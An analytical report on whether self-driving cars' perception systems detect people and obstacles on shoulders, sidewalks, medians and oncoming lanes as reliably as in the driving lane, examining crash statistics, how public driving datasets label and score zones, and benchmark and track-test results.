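# How well self-driving cars detect people and obstacles outside normal driving lanes

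## What "outside the lane" means and how a self-driving car detects objects

A self-driving car's computer steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver. To do this, it needs a constantly updated list of the vehicles, people, debris and free space around the car. Engineers call the part of the system that produces this list perception. In ordinary driving, the car stays in marked lanes, and most of the objects that affect its next move are in those lanes or about to enter them. Perception of shoulders, sidewalks, medians and oncoming lanes matters most when the car has to leave its lane or when somebody steps into that lane.

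A self-driving car is travelling at 40 mph on a two-lane road when a pallet slides off the truck ahead. Within half a second, or about 9 metres of travel, the software must commit either to braking hard in the lane or to steering onto the right shoulder, which its object list shows as empty. The shoulder may be empty, or the system may have failed to report someone standing there. The list is equally reliable for both places if such failures are as rare on the shoulder as in the lane, but if they are more common on the shoulder, steering is more dangerous than the list indicates. This report covers whether detection differs by location, for which places and objects, and why.

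### The zones of a street

"Off-lane" here means any place outside the lanes for the car's own direction and outside marked crosswalks.

| Zone | What it is | Off-lane? |
|---|---|---|
| Own lane | The lane the car is travelling in | No |
| Adjacent lane | A neighbouring lane in the same direction | No |
| Oncoming lane | A lane for traffic in the opposite direction | Yes |
| Marked crosswalk | A painted pedestrian crossing | No |
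| Shoulder | The strip beside the travel lanes, for stopped vehicles and emergencies | Yes |
| Sidewalk | A surface built for people on foot | Yes |
| Median | The area between the two roadways of a divided highway | Yes |
| Alley edge | The sides and mouth of a narrow service street | Yes |

Off-lane areas therefore include parts of the road, such as oncoming lanes, bicycle lanes and parking lanes. An oncoming lane is paved, marked and used by traffic, and it counts as off-lane only because the car does not normally drive there. Crash records use different categories. *Crash Typing Definitions*, a list of codes for classifying collisions, puts paved shoulders, bike lanes and parking lanes in one category and unpaved shoulders in another.

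The Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the national manual on signs and road markings, also recognises unpainted crosswalks, where the line of a sidewalk continues across an intersection. This report classifies a person in an unpainted crosswalk by the lane they are standing in. The same manual defines a "clear zone" as the roadside border where an errant driver can stop or regain control, which may include the shoulder and a slope beyond it. Road designers have long planned for vehicles that leave the lane, but a clear zone is ground that a vehicle can cross, and people may still be standing on it.

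### Driver assistance and automated driving

FHWA uses "driving automation system" for any technology that assists or replaces the human operator. The term covers both driver assistance and automated driving systems (ADS). Driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking, steers or brakes while a human remains responsible. An ADS performs the whole driving task within stated limits, without human supervision. Waymo, the Alphabet company that operates driverless taxis in several US cities, uses an ADS.

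*Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), cites a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes for vehicles whose automatic braking detects pedestrians. That is a useful reduction, but most such crashes still happen, even with a human driver who can also react. An ADS has no such driver. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the idea of improving driver assistance until it becomes full autonomy a "false summit". Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, but the sensors do differ. Some driver-assistance cars use only cameras, so a weakness found in tests of one may not exist in a car that also has lidar and radar.

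### From sensors to steering

Detection starts with the car's sensors. Cameras record colour and fine detail, which software needs to read a sign or tell a person from a post. Waymo (2026) describes 17-megapixel cameras on its current, sixth-generation system. Lidar sends out laser light and measures the reflections, which gives the shape and distance of objects as a cloud of points, by day or night. Waymo's current cars also have short-range lidars to detect people and opening doors close to the vehicle, where centimetres matter. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and it keeps working in rain, fog and snow that obscure a camera's view.

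All of these sensors can detect objects beyond the lane lines. A pedestrian on the sidewalk reflects laser light just as well as one in the road. If detection differs by location, the cause must be either physical (distance, viewing angle, or a parked van blocking the view) or in the software that processes the sensor data.

Next, a neural network combines the sensor data and outputs the objects it detects, typically as boxes, each with a position, a size, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Tracking then links boxes from successive moments into one object, such as a person walking at a certain speed. It can also keep a record of an object during a gap in the data. In an example from Waymo (2021), a car overtakes a truck on a freeway and disappears behind it, and the software accounts for the possibility that the car is still there before attempting to merge.

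Prediction estimates where each tracked object will go over the next few seconds, and planning chooses a path and speed for the car. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which a separate layer of software checks the proposed path before the car follows it. Such a check can reject a path that runs too close to a known pedestrian, but it helps less when the pedestrian is missing from the data it uses.

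The car also uses a high-definition map, which stores the positions of lane edges and crosswalks to within centimetres or decimetres. Waymo treats this map as an input alongside the sensors, especially useful in poor visibility.

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, without separate stages, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo trains its stages jointly but keeps explicit objects as an intermediate output. A pure end-to-end system may have no object list to inspect, so an outsider would have to infer from how the car drives that it missed a pedestrian.

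### How to score a detector

Suppose four people are on a street and the detector outputs five boxes labelled "person". Ranked by confidence, they look like this:

| Confidence | Really a person? | Recall so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | No, a post | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | No, a poster | 0.75 | 0.60 |

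Recall is the share of real people that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are right. Engineers set a threshold and drop every box whose confidence score falls below it. At a threshold of 0.5, four boxes remain, three around people and one around the post, which is a false alarm. The detector has found three of the four people, so recall is 0.75 and the miss rate, which is one minus recall, is 0.25. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false alarm but loses another person, so the detector now misses half the people on the street. Engineers therefore have to balance the risk of braking for a poster against the risk of driving at a person.

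Average precision (AP) summarises the whole ranking in one number between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, it is the average, over all the real people, of the precision at the row where each person is first found, with zero for anyone never found. Here that gives (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. AP is not a detection rate, so an AP of 0.10 does not mean that the detector misses nine people in ten. False alarms with high confidence also lower AP, as do boxes that fit badly, because benchmarks accept a box only if it overlaps the true outline by a set amount.

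These scores usually measure detection in single images, but a car captures many images in a row. At ten frames a second, it captures five in our half-second. If each frame had an independent 25% chance of a miss, all five would fail about once in a thousand times. Real misses tend to occur together, because the van that hides someone's legs in one frame also hides them in the next. The true chance of a miss in all five frames is therefore somewhere between one in a thousand and one in four, and a single-image benchmark isn't enough to determine where.

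Pooling results from different locations can also hide poor detection in the less common ones. For example, if a detector finds 92% of the 900 people on sidewalks in a test set but only half of the 20 people on shoulders, its overall recall is still 91%.

### Four different failures

When someone says that a car "didn't see" a person on the shoulder, one of several things may have happened. The detector may have produced no box because the person was far off, hidden, or unlike anything in its training data. It may have produced a box that later software discarded because its confidence was low or a rule excluded that location. Or the person may have stayed on the list, but the software predicted that they would stand still, and they walked into the road. This kind of prediction error contributed to an Uber test car's fatal collision with a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

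The remaining failure is in the test rather than the car. The benchmark never counted people in that place, so nobody knows how often the detector finds them, and its performance there could be good or bad. More training images might help a detector that fails to draw a box around an object, but they won't fix a rule that deletes correct boxes.

A track experiment shows how hard it is to tell from outside a car whether its software missed an object or detected it and did not respond. For *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment* (2022), Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang drove two models of driver-assistance car, three vehicles of each, at 40 mph towards an inflatable figure that crossed the track. In 120 trials, Model A displayed no detection, gave no alert and never braked. Model B displayed a pedestrian icon in 122 of 123 trials but braked in only 103, so it usually detected the figure even when it did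 not brake. Not braking may not have been a failure, because the team timed the crossing so that the figure would just clear the car's path if the car did nothing. For Model A, the observers could see only the display and the car's behaviour, so they could not tell whether the software never detected the figure or detected and discarded it.

### Where pedestrians die

*Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives the latest official US count: 7,080 pedestrian deaths on public roads in 2024. Of these, 73% occurred away from intersections, 18% at intersections, and 9% (roughly 640 people) at "other" locations: shoulders, sidewalks, medians, parking lanes, bicycle lanes, driveway entrances and paths. About three quarters of all the deaths happened in the dark.

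The sheet doesn't list sidewalks or shoulders separately. An older edition of NHTSA's *Pedestrians*, with 2015 data, put 5% of deaths on shoulders and roadsides and another 5% at the remaining places. If that even split still holds, shoulders account for about 300 deaths a year. The off-lane share could be higher than 9%, because the large group away from intersections includes people in an oncoming lane as well as people in the striking vehicle's own lane.

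Other counts hint at who these people are. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) attributes 1,162 of the 2024 deaths to interstates, freeways and expressways, where the victims include stranded motorists, road workers, tow-truck drivers and emergency crews. These people have reason to be on a shoulder, though some will have died in a travel lane. The report also states that 62.2% of pedestrian deaths in 2024 happened where there was no sidewalk. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because under NHTSA's *2024 FARS/CRSS Coding Manual for Pedestrian Bicyclist Crash Typing* (2026), coders also enter "none noted" when they cannot tell whether a sidewalk existed. A "yes" means only that the site had a sidewalk, not that the victim was on it.

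Public-road figures also leave out deaths on driveways, in parking lots and on other private property. The National Safety Council cites an estimate of 8,747 pedestrian deaths in 2024, including those on private property.

All these numbers cover US traffic as a whole, where nearly all vehicles have human drivers. They can't be used to compare the risk of standing in one place with the risk of standing in another, because that would require knowing how much time people spend in each. Jackson and colleagues note that the country has no good national data even on how far people walk. The figures do show that off-lane deaths are a minority but still number in the hundreds every year.

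### The claim and the obvious objection

The common claim is that self-driving cars detect people and obstacles less well outside the driving lane. The reasoning is that cars collect their data from the lane, engineers care most about what is in the car's path, and a detector gets good at what its training rewards.

City driving data include many people on sidewalks, which is the simplest reason to doubt that detectors do worse outside the lane. KITTI, a widely used set of road images from 2012, has up to 30 pedestrians in a single image, many of them probably outside the traffic lanes. Detectors trained on such images see many examples of people on sidewalks, and the usual scoring gives them the same credit for a pedestrian wherever that person stands. In the one direct comparison, *PLoc* (Yang and Peng, 2024), ten image detectors scored lower for people on the road than for people off it.

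But this objection is much easier to support for a sidewalk at noon than for a motorist beside a broken-down car on a freeway shoulder at night, or a mattress in the oncoming lane. A swerving car might be heading for the shoulder or the oncoming lane.

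## Which parts of the street are labelled and scored in driving datasets

A detector learns to find a motorist on a highway shoulder from examples of people on shoulders, or from similar-looking examples elsewhere. Companies keep most of their data private, so outsiders have to rely on public datasets to find out how many such examples exist. A public dataset usually consists of sensor recordings, labels that mark where each object was, and a scoring rule. Several datasets label or score objects only within a set area of ground, and the effect on a detector depends on how engineers treat the area outside it.

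### From a drawn box to a trained detector

To make a 3D label, an annotator looks at the lidar points and camera images from one moment and fits a box around each object. The annotator also assigns each object a class, such as "pedestrian", and an identity that stays the same from frame to frame. Software often refines and adds to these labels. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) describes a highway dataset for which annotators labelled more than 2,000 scenes. Programs then smoothed the objects' paths, filled short gaps and added 3D boxes for objects that only an image detector had found. A tyre on the verge gets no label if both the annotator and the image detector miss it.

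For each of many positions, the network outputs a probability p that an object is present. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, a measure of how far these probabilities are from the labels. In a common version, the loss is −ln p at a position with a labelled object and −ln(1 − p) at a position without one.

If a person stands in an unlabelled area and the network correctly outputs p = 0.8, the formula for empty positions still applies and gives a loss of −ln 0.2, or 1.61. An output of 0.1 would give a loss of only 0.11. Training therefore pushes the network towards reporting nothing there.

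Masking keeps a network from learning to treat unlabelled areas as empty. Engineers multiply the loss by zero throughout the unlabelled area, so the network's outputs there have no effect on training. This also means that the network isn't trained to detect objects in that area. KITTI, the 2012 image set, marks some unlabelled regions as "DontCare", and the notes that come with its code suggest using these marks to keep a detector from learning such regions as background.

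Google's TensorFlow training code for Waymo's public data deletes every lidar point inside an area that Waymo left unlabelled. The file *official/projects/pointpillars/utils/wod_processor.py* (2024) does this when it prepares data for PointPillars, a lidar detector that sorts points into vertical columns above a grid on the ground. Training therefore never penalises the network for detecting a person in such an area, but it also provides no examples of people there. On the road those points are present, so the detector has to handle a part of the scene that was always blank in training. This is only one codebase, and other teams may mask the loss or leave the area as background.

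Leaving real objects unlabelled can harm training even when nobody has marked out a zone. Ghilotti and colleagues trained a camera-only detector on images in which objects remain visible up to roughly a kilometre away, but gave it 3D labels only within 250 metres. They blame a "sub-optimal and weak training signal" on this mismatch and on the detector's coarse distance steps, but ran no experiment to separate the two causes. Missing labels at the side of the road could have the same effect, but this example concerns distance.

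### Where the labels stop

The most explicit boundary comes from *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of city driving from the former self-driving company Argo AI. Its labels cover only objects within five metres of the mapped drivable area. A sidewalk along the kerb usually falls within that distance, and so does a 3-metre highway shoulder, even where the map leaves the shoulder out of the drivable area. The rule excludes the far side of a plaza, a deep front yard or the middle of a wide grass median.

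This limit is sensible for a car that stays in its lane, because someone six metres from the road edge needs more than four seconds to reach it at a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres per second. But a car that leaves the road at 40 mph and an angle of 10 degrees moves sideways at about 3 metres per second and crosses the five-metre strip in 1.6 seconds.

The boundary of the labelled area is less uniform in Waymo's public perception dataset. According to Waymo's *Perception* page, each scene may include a "No Label Zone", an area where nobody drew 3D boxes, such as the opposite side of a highway. Waymo stores each zone as a polygon on the ground and flags every lidar point inside it, and the TensorFlow code uses these flags to select what to delete. Leaving out the opposite side matters little where a concrete barrier keeps the car from getting there, but on an undivided road a swerving car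 might enter the oncoming lane.

Researchers who submit results must identify for Waymo's scoring code which of their predicted boxes overlap a No Label Zone. Otherwise, correctly detecting an unlabelled person there would count as a false alarm. As a result, the scores don't measure how well a detector performs in these zones.

Other limits apply everywhere in the scene. Waymo cut the main lidar's range to 75 metres for the public release. Its *3D Detection* rules also exclude from scoring any labelled object that no lidar point hit, so a pedestrian completely hidden from the lidar by a parked van doesn't count as a miss. Waymo groups the results by object type and by distance (under 35 metres, 35 to 50, and beyond 50), which doesn't separate people in the car's lane from people on the sidewalk at the same distance.

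nuScenes, another widely used set of city recordings, limits its scores by distance too. Its published rules count pedestrians within 40 metres of the car and traffic cones within 30. At 40 mph, a car covers 40 metres in 2.2 seconds. KITTI's labels cover only what its forward camera shows, out to a useful range of about 70 metres in Ghilotti and colleagues' comparison of datasets. These limits take no account of street zones, but a person far down the shoulder can still fall outside them.

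Some obstacles also go unscored because they have no object category. Argoverse's *3D Object Detection* rules score 26 categories out to 150 metres, including strollers, wheelchairs and dogs, but none for loose debris. Waymo's 3D boxes cover vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. A mattress in the oncoming lane has no category in either dataset, so missing it does not lower a detector's score.

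### Benchmarks for debris and unknown objects

Researchers have built separate benchmarks for the objects that these categories leave out. Most of them ask the software to mark the individual pixels that belong to an obstacle, instead of drawing a box. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, introduced two such test sets and compared them with older ones, including Lost and Found, a collection of German street scenes with objects placed on the road. The pixel shares they report show how much of each picture counts towards the score:

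| Test set | Where an object can count | Share of pixels scored |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | On the road surface | 15.4% |
| RoadObstacle21 | On the road surface | 39.2% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Anywhere in the scene | 96.0% |

RoadObstacle21 labels every object visually enclosed by the drivable area as an obstacle, and everything outside the road as "void", which the scoring ignores. Chan and colleagues wanted to test whether the road ahead is free of hazards, and the rule is reasonable for that purpose. The drivable area presumably includes oncoming lanes, so the dataset may help measure how well a system detects a pallet there, but it can't measure detection of a pallet on a grass verge or a sidewalk.

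RoadAnomaly21 scores the whole scene, but it has only 100 test images, all collected from the web. It defines an anomaly as something that fits none of the 19 classes in Cityscapes, a standard set of labelled street images, and those classes include people. A stranded motorist on the shoulder therefore counts as "not anomaly", and a program that marks the motorist as an obstacle is scored as wrong. The set can test whether a program detects a cow or a sleigh at the roadside, but not whether it detects a person.

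### Common and rare positions

Counts of labelled pedestrians in each zone would be useful, but dataset statistics usually group objects by category and distance, not by zone. ApolloScape-R, the relabelled image set used in Yang and Peng's comparison, is an exception because its labels separate people on the road from people off it.

A short program could produce the missing counts by looking up the ground under each pedestrian's feet. Waymo publishes road boundaries and crosswalks for its scenes, and for some frames it also labels individual lidar points as road, kerb, sidewalk or other ground. Argoverse 2 includes crosswalks and drivable areas, so the same method would work there. Pedestrians on shoulders would be harder to count, because neither dataset has a separate ground class for shoulders.

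Without counts, the best guide to what a dataset contains is how each team chose its recordings. Adults on city sidewalks are common. People in a lane away from a crosswalk are less common in ordinary driving, but Wilson and colleagues picked the Argoverse 2 scenes by hand and looked for crowds, cut-ins and jaywalking. Training on these scenes gives a detector more examples of people in the road than random driving would, but the dataset can't be used to estimate how often such events happen in real traffic.

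People on highway shoulders and debris beside the road are much harder to find in public data. Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that an edge case for a self-driving car is anything its training data under-represents, even if it looks ordinary to a human. Road workers and tow-truck crews wear bright yellow so that drivers will notice them, but Koopman's team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

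A driving dataset may contain few people in a certain place, or few people with the clothing, posture and surroundings typical of that place. A person crouching beside a jacked-up car is unusual in both ways. More pictures of office workers on sidewalks would add many off-lane pedestrians, but might do little to help a detector recognize someone changing a wheel.

### How a detector can get worse without losing points

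Suppose a test set has 100 people inside the region that the benchmark scores and 40 outside it. Detector A finds 90% of the people in both areas. Detector B also finds 90% of the people inside the region, but only half of those outside it. For simplicity, assume that neither detector draws a box where there is no person.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| People found inside the region | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
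| People found outside the region | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Recall in the benchmark | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recall over all 140 people | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Precision if the benchmark ignores boxes outside | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Precision if it counts them as false alarms | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Detectors A and B have the same recall on the benchmark, although B misses five times as many people outside the scored region. Engineers who compare only the scores have no reason to prefer A.

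The last row shows a worse case, in which the people outside the region have no labels and the scoring code counts detections of them as false alarms. A loses precision for every person it correctly finds there. B scores higher because it finds fewer of them. A team that chose models by this score would favour those that miss people outside the region. Void areas and No Label Zones prevent this mistake, provided that the scoring code applies them.

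### Weighting errors by their effect on driving

Ordinary average precision counts a missed pedestrian beside the car's path the same as one across a plaza. Some researchers have tried to correct this by giving more weight to errors that matter for driving. Depending on how the weighting works, missing a person just outside the lane could count for more or less than before.

*Support distance error* measures how wrong a detector is about the gap between the car and an object. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* defines it as the larger of the errors in the sideways and lengthwise gaps. A detection counts as correct if the error is below 20 centimetres, a limit chosen after even human-drawn boxes were found to be off by 10 centimetres on average.

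Their weighted score divides each object's importance by the cube of its distance, to emphasise objects close to the car's trajectory. The detector PV-RCNN beat PointPillars by 0.797 to 0.720 on ordinary average precision, but PointPillars came out slightly ahead on the weighted score, at 0.817 to 0.808. The detectors differed mostly in how well they handled faraway objects.

A weight based on the car's path may undervalue the places the car would need for an escape, because the path in recorded data is normally the one the car drove, which hardly ever leaves the lane. A simple calculation shows when this happens.

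If a person is on the shoulder, 3 metres from the path, and 100 other objects are each 30 metres from it, the person makes up about 1% of the total when every object counts equally. Weighting each object by the inverse cube of its distance from the path gives the person a weight of 1/27 and each other object 1/27,000, which raises the person's share to 91%.

If there is also a cyclist 1 metre from the path, with a weight of 1, the person's share drops to under 4%. If the car then steers towards the shoulder, so that its new path passes 1 metre from the person, the person's weight also rises to 1, and missing them counts 27 times as much as before. But the planner chose the shoulder using the earlier detection, when the person had little weight in the score. The worry that such weights favour the lane over the shoulder is therefore justified, but they do not treat the shoulder worse than plain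 average precision does. Engineers could fix much of the problem by calculating the weight for every path the car might take, including emergency ones, and using the largest.

A *planner-centric metric* instead measures how much detection errors change the car's plan. It runs the same planning software twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compares the results. In the version discussed in the egocentric paper, the planner assigns a probability to each possible path, and the metric is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. This is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all paths, where P is a path's probability with the true objects and Q is its probability with the detected ones.

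In our pallet example, suppose that when the planner is given the true list, which includes the person on the shoulder, it brakes with probability 0.9 and moves onto the shoulder with probability 0.1. If the detector misses the person, the probabilities become 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 3 + 0.1 × ln(1/7), or about 0.79, which is a large error. On an ordinary stretch of road with no pallet, the planner stays in the lane whether or not anyone is on the shoulder, so the same miss produces a divergence close to zero.

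This metric can therefore give the shoulder its proper weight, but only if the test set contains emergencies and the planner evaluates paths that leave the lane. The second condition is hard to meet. The egocentric paper notes that the planner learns from recorded trajectories, and that the score may change drastically with a different planner. A planner trained on ordinary driving will rarely choose the shoulder, so the score will rarely show that the detector missed someone there.

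### Longer range and rarer scenes

Two recent datasets fill some of these gaps. TruckDrive is the more useful one for road shoulders. Of its 3,828 recordings, 3,244 come from highways in eight US states, and its labels reach 400 metres in 3D and 1,000 metres in camera images. Ghilotti and colleagues show examples that include a person repairing a stopped car, a pedestrian next to a stopped truck and workers at a construction site. The dataset also labels tyres, roadkill and other debris.

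For scoring, the team merged 85 detailed classes into nine, so the scores don't show how well a system detects each kind of object. "Person" also includes animals, and "RoadObstruction" combines tyres and potholes with cones and barrels. A good score for that group could come mainly from cones, which are designed to be easy to see. Vehicles in parking lots go into a "DontCare" group. Only 367 recordings, just under 10%, were made at night, although most US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

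Labelling objects at longer range has not solved long-range detection either. The average precision of a model that combines lidar and cameras fell from 0.32 within 50 metres to 0.23 at 150 to 250 metres. The camera-only model fell from 0.36 to 0.003. Ghilotti and colleagues trained these models on TruckDrive, so a lack of labels beyond 100 metres can't explain the drop. They point to the shrunken images and coarse grids needed to fit the models into memory. A loaded truck at 120 km/h takes 150 to 200 metres to stop, so it needs to detect a person beside a broken-down car at these distances. The paper reports results only by distance, and comparing the shoulder with the lane would require sorting the labels again.

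Waymo's newer dataset, *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), contains 4,021 clips of unusual situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving. In one batch of logs covering 6.4 million miles, automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers accepted about 30% of that. Intersections, debris and pedestrians are the largest groups.

The selection rules still favour the car's own path. The debris rule covers objects on that path that could cause damage, as well as animals on the road and abnormal conditions such as flooding or a roadside fire. The pedestrian rules cover people who cross in poor visibility, behave unexpectedly or do something unsafe around the car. Someone standing quietly on a shoulder meets none of these rules, but may appear in a clip selected for another reason.

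The dataset also can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because it has no object boxes. Human raters graded three possible five-second paths for each chosen moment, on a scale from 0 to 10. A model gets the full grade of a rated path if its own path stays close enough. In an emergency, raters can approve driving partly off the road when that is a reasonable way to avoid a crash. Xu and colleagues note that a common automatic score heavily penalises leaving the road even in such cases.

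At speeds above about 25 mph, a model's path can be 1.8 metres to the side of the rated path after five seconds and still receive full marks. On a 3-metre shoulder, that difference can determine whether the car passes a person or hits them. A model could also score 10 for a swerve without having detected the person, if its path happened to resemble the approved one.

It is uncertain how far this applies to cars in service, because companies may use different rules for their private data. Waymo says on its *About* page that the public release is "only a fraction" of the data that trains its driving system, and warns against using it to judge how a real vehicle performs. Waymo found the rare clips by searching its own logs with automatic labels for objects, tracks and maps, most of which outsiders will never see. It may well label the far side of the highway in that private data. An academic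 detector trained on the public set has a known gap there, which a Waymo taxi may or may not share.

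## Measured detection by location: benchmark studies and track tests

The most direct test of the common claim contradicts it. Yang and Peng selected the images with pedestrians from ApolloScape, a set of more than 140,000 images that the Chinese company Baidu recorded on city streets. They relabelled each pedestrian as on or off the road and ran ten image detectors, published between 2015 and 2023, on the new set. Every detector scored lower for people on the road than for people off it.

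| Detector | AP, on road | AP, off road | AP for large figures, on road | AP for large figures, off road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.045 | 0.061 | 0.137 | 0.205 |
| RetinaNet | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.169 | 0.190 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 0.045 | 0.072 | 0.148 | 0.240 |
| FCOS | 0.053 | 0.069 | 0.168 | 0.221 |
| RepPoints | 0.044 | 0.061 | 0.155 | 0.224 |
| ATSS | 0.047 | 0.060 | 0.161 | 0.238 |
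| Deformable DETR | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.107 | 0.119 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 0.037 | 0.060 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| YOLOX | 0.061 | 0.080 | 0.184 | 0.225 |
| DDQ | 0.066 | 0.120 | 0.164 | 0.262 |
| Mean of the ten | 0.047 | 0.066 | 0.150 | 0.211 |

These scores average over several overlap requirements, some of them very strict. When a box needs only 50% overlap with the true outline, the mean scores rise to 0.088 on the road and 0.145 off it, and the gap widens. DDQ, the newest detector and the best overall, also has the largest gap. RetinaNet and Deformable DETR have nearly equal main scores on and off the road. The paper states in one sentence that five of the models do better on the road, but its tables, abstract and conclusion indicate the opposite.

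Yang and Peng argue that detectors should be better at detecting people on the road, who are in more danger. Their proposed criterion, PLoc, weights pedestrians by location, for instance 1.0 on the road and 0.5 on the sidewalk. In training, it averages the loss separately for each group and adds the two weighted averages. If the two averages are equal before weighting, people on the road account for two thirds of the total loss, however few of them there are.

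The paper reports no detector trained with these weights, so their effect on either group is unknown. Like weights based on the car's usual path, they could give too little importance to a person standing where the car has to swerve.

### What could produce the gap

All twenty scores in the main comparison are very low, between 0.03 and 0.12. *OPEDD* (Neigel, Ameli and colleagues, 2020) reports that YOLOv3, an older detector than most of the ten compared here, scored 0.34 on people in woods, fields and construction sites. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable because the images differ, but detectors that score so low on ordinary city streets are probably failing at something besides finding people.

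One possible explanation is the labelling. The relabelling implies that the detectors had to sort people into the two groups as well as find them. If so, a perfectly placed box with the wrong label would count as a miss in one group and a false alarm in the other.

Suppose a detector finds all 100 people on the sidewalk and all 20 in the road, but mislabels the location of one in ten people in each group. It labels 28 people as on the road, 18 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.64. It labels 92 as off the road, 90 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.98. Recall is 0.90 in both groups. Although the detector found everyone, its precision is much lower for the road, only because fewer people are there.

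Yang and Peng do not report how many people are in each group. Neigel and colleagues note that pedestrians in city driving data mostly appear towards the sides of the image, and directly ahead only when the car faces a crossing. If ApolloScape follows that pattern, people on the road are the minority, and confusion between the labels would produce a gap in the same direction as the one the study found. Agreement among the ten detectors does little to rule this out, because they all used the same images and labels.

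Size is a less likely explanation for the gap. Distant people look small and are hard to detect, but the gap persists in all ten models even among people who appear large.

Posture and hidden body parts could still affect detection. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examined pedestrian detectors trained on CityPersons, a set of city street images in which people are labelled. The detectors missed people seen from the side more often than people seen from the front or back. That would lower scores for people on the road, since someone crossing in front of a car is usually seen from the side. But the detectors also missed people more often when their legs were together, as they usually are when someone waits at a kerb or stands beside a broken-down car.

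In the same study, detectors missed people with straight arms more often than people with bent arms, even though people with straight arms were three times as common.

Hiding any body joint raised the miss rate too. A typical case is a person behind a parked vehicle, with only the head and upper body showing. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, list published CityPersons results that show how large this effect can be. Miss rates ran from 5.8% to 7.3% for people at least 90% visible, and from 33% to 53% for people less than 65% visible. (These are averages over nine confidence thresholds, which allow between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image.)

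An occlusion effect of that size could outweigh the difference that Yang and Peng measured. It could also bias the comparison in either direction, because parked cars hide people on the sidewalk and moving traffic hides people in the road. Separating the effects of location and occlusion would require comparing people who are equally visible in both places, and the ApolloScape-R results don't include that comparison.

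I would therefore read the study narrowly.

This result is evidence against a general rule that cameras detect people less well off the road, at least for sidewalks in Chinese cities. It is much weaker evidence that detectors are better there. It also doesn't show how well they detect people in the oncoming lane, because people there count as on the road in ApolloScape-R but are off-lane for a car that keeps to its own side.

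### Detection at a distance

Distance has a clearer effect than location. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 pedestrian detectors, 11 for each of four network designs, and split the clearly visible people in CityPersons at about 22 metres, roughly the distance a car needs to stop from 30 km/h on a slippery road. Average miss rates for the four designs ranged from 3.8% to 5.2% for people nearer than this and from 9.0% to 12.4% for people further away. The split is not based on lanes, so a person on a nearby sidewalk and a person just in front of the car both count as near.

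Lidar detectors also get worse with distance, as Peri, Li and colleagues found in *An Empirical Analysis of Range for 3D Object Detection* (2023). They trained PointPillars, the column-based lidar detector, on Argoverse 2 with three maximum ranges. They scored it from 0 to 100, combining average precision with errors in position, size and heading across all object types.

| Maximum range in training | Score at 0–50 m | Score at 50–100 m | Score at 100–150 m |
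|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 31.5 | – | – |
| 100 m | 26.9 | 13.1 | – |
| 150 m | 16.9 | 9.4 | 5.3 |

Extending the detector's range worsens its results close to the car, partly because of the grid it lays over the ground. To limit computing time, the team used wider cells for longer ranges: 12.5 centimetres for the 50-metre version, 25 for the 100-metre version and 50, enough to fit a standing person in one cell, for the 150-metre version.

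Distance cannot explain a difference in detection between the lane and the shoulder, though, because a person 80 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side is only 10 centimetres further from the car than a person 80 metres straight ahead. Long-range results still matter for the shoulder because a car at 65 mph covers 80 metres in under three seconds and has to judge whether the shoulder is clear while anyone on it is still far away.

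Peri and colleagues tried to train a detector specifically for objects 50 to 100 metres away by removing everything nearer from its training data. Its score in that range fell from 13.1 to 9.6. Adding extra copies of distant objects lowered it further, to 7.7. The detector had evidently learned something from nearby objects that helped it detect distant ones. If the same holds across street zones, people on sidewalks are useful training examples for detecting people on shoulders, and a team that only duplicated its few shoulder scenes could make detection there worse. This analogy is limited because the experiment varied distance, not position across the road.

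Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, studied the detection of stop signs, which normally stand beside the lane. They ran five image detectors on scenes from a driving simulator and checked the findings against recordings from a real test vehicle. Detection was less robust at greater distances, and poor light from fog or a low sun reduced robustness the most.

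The study judged detection against the distance a car needs to stop. At 30 mph with a one-second reaction time, that is 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt, so rain roughly doubles the range at which the detector must be reliable. The study did not test the same stop sign in the lane, and stop signs vary far less than people.

### People away from city streets

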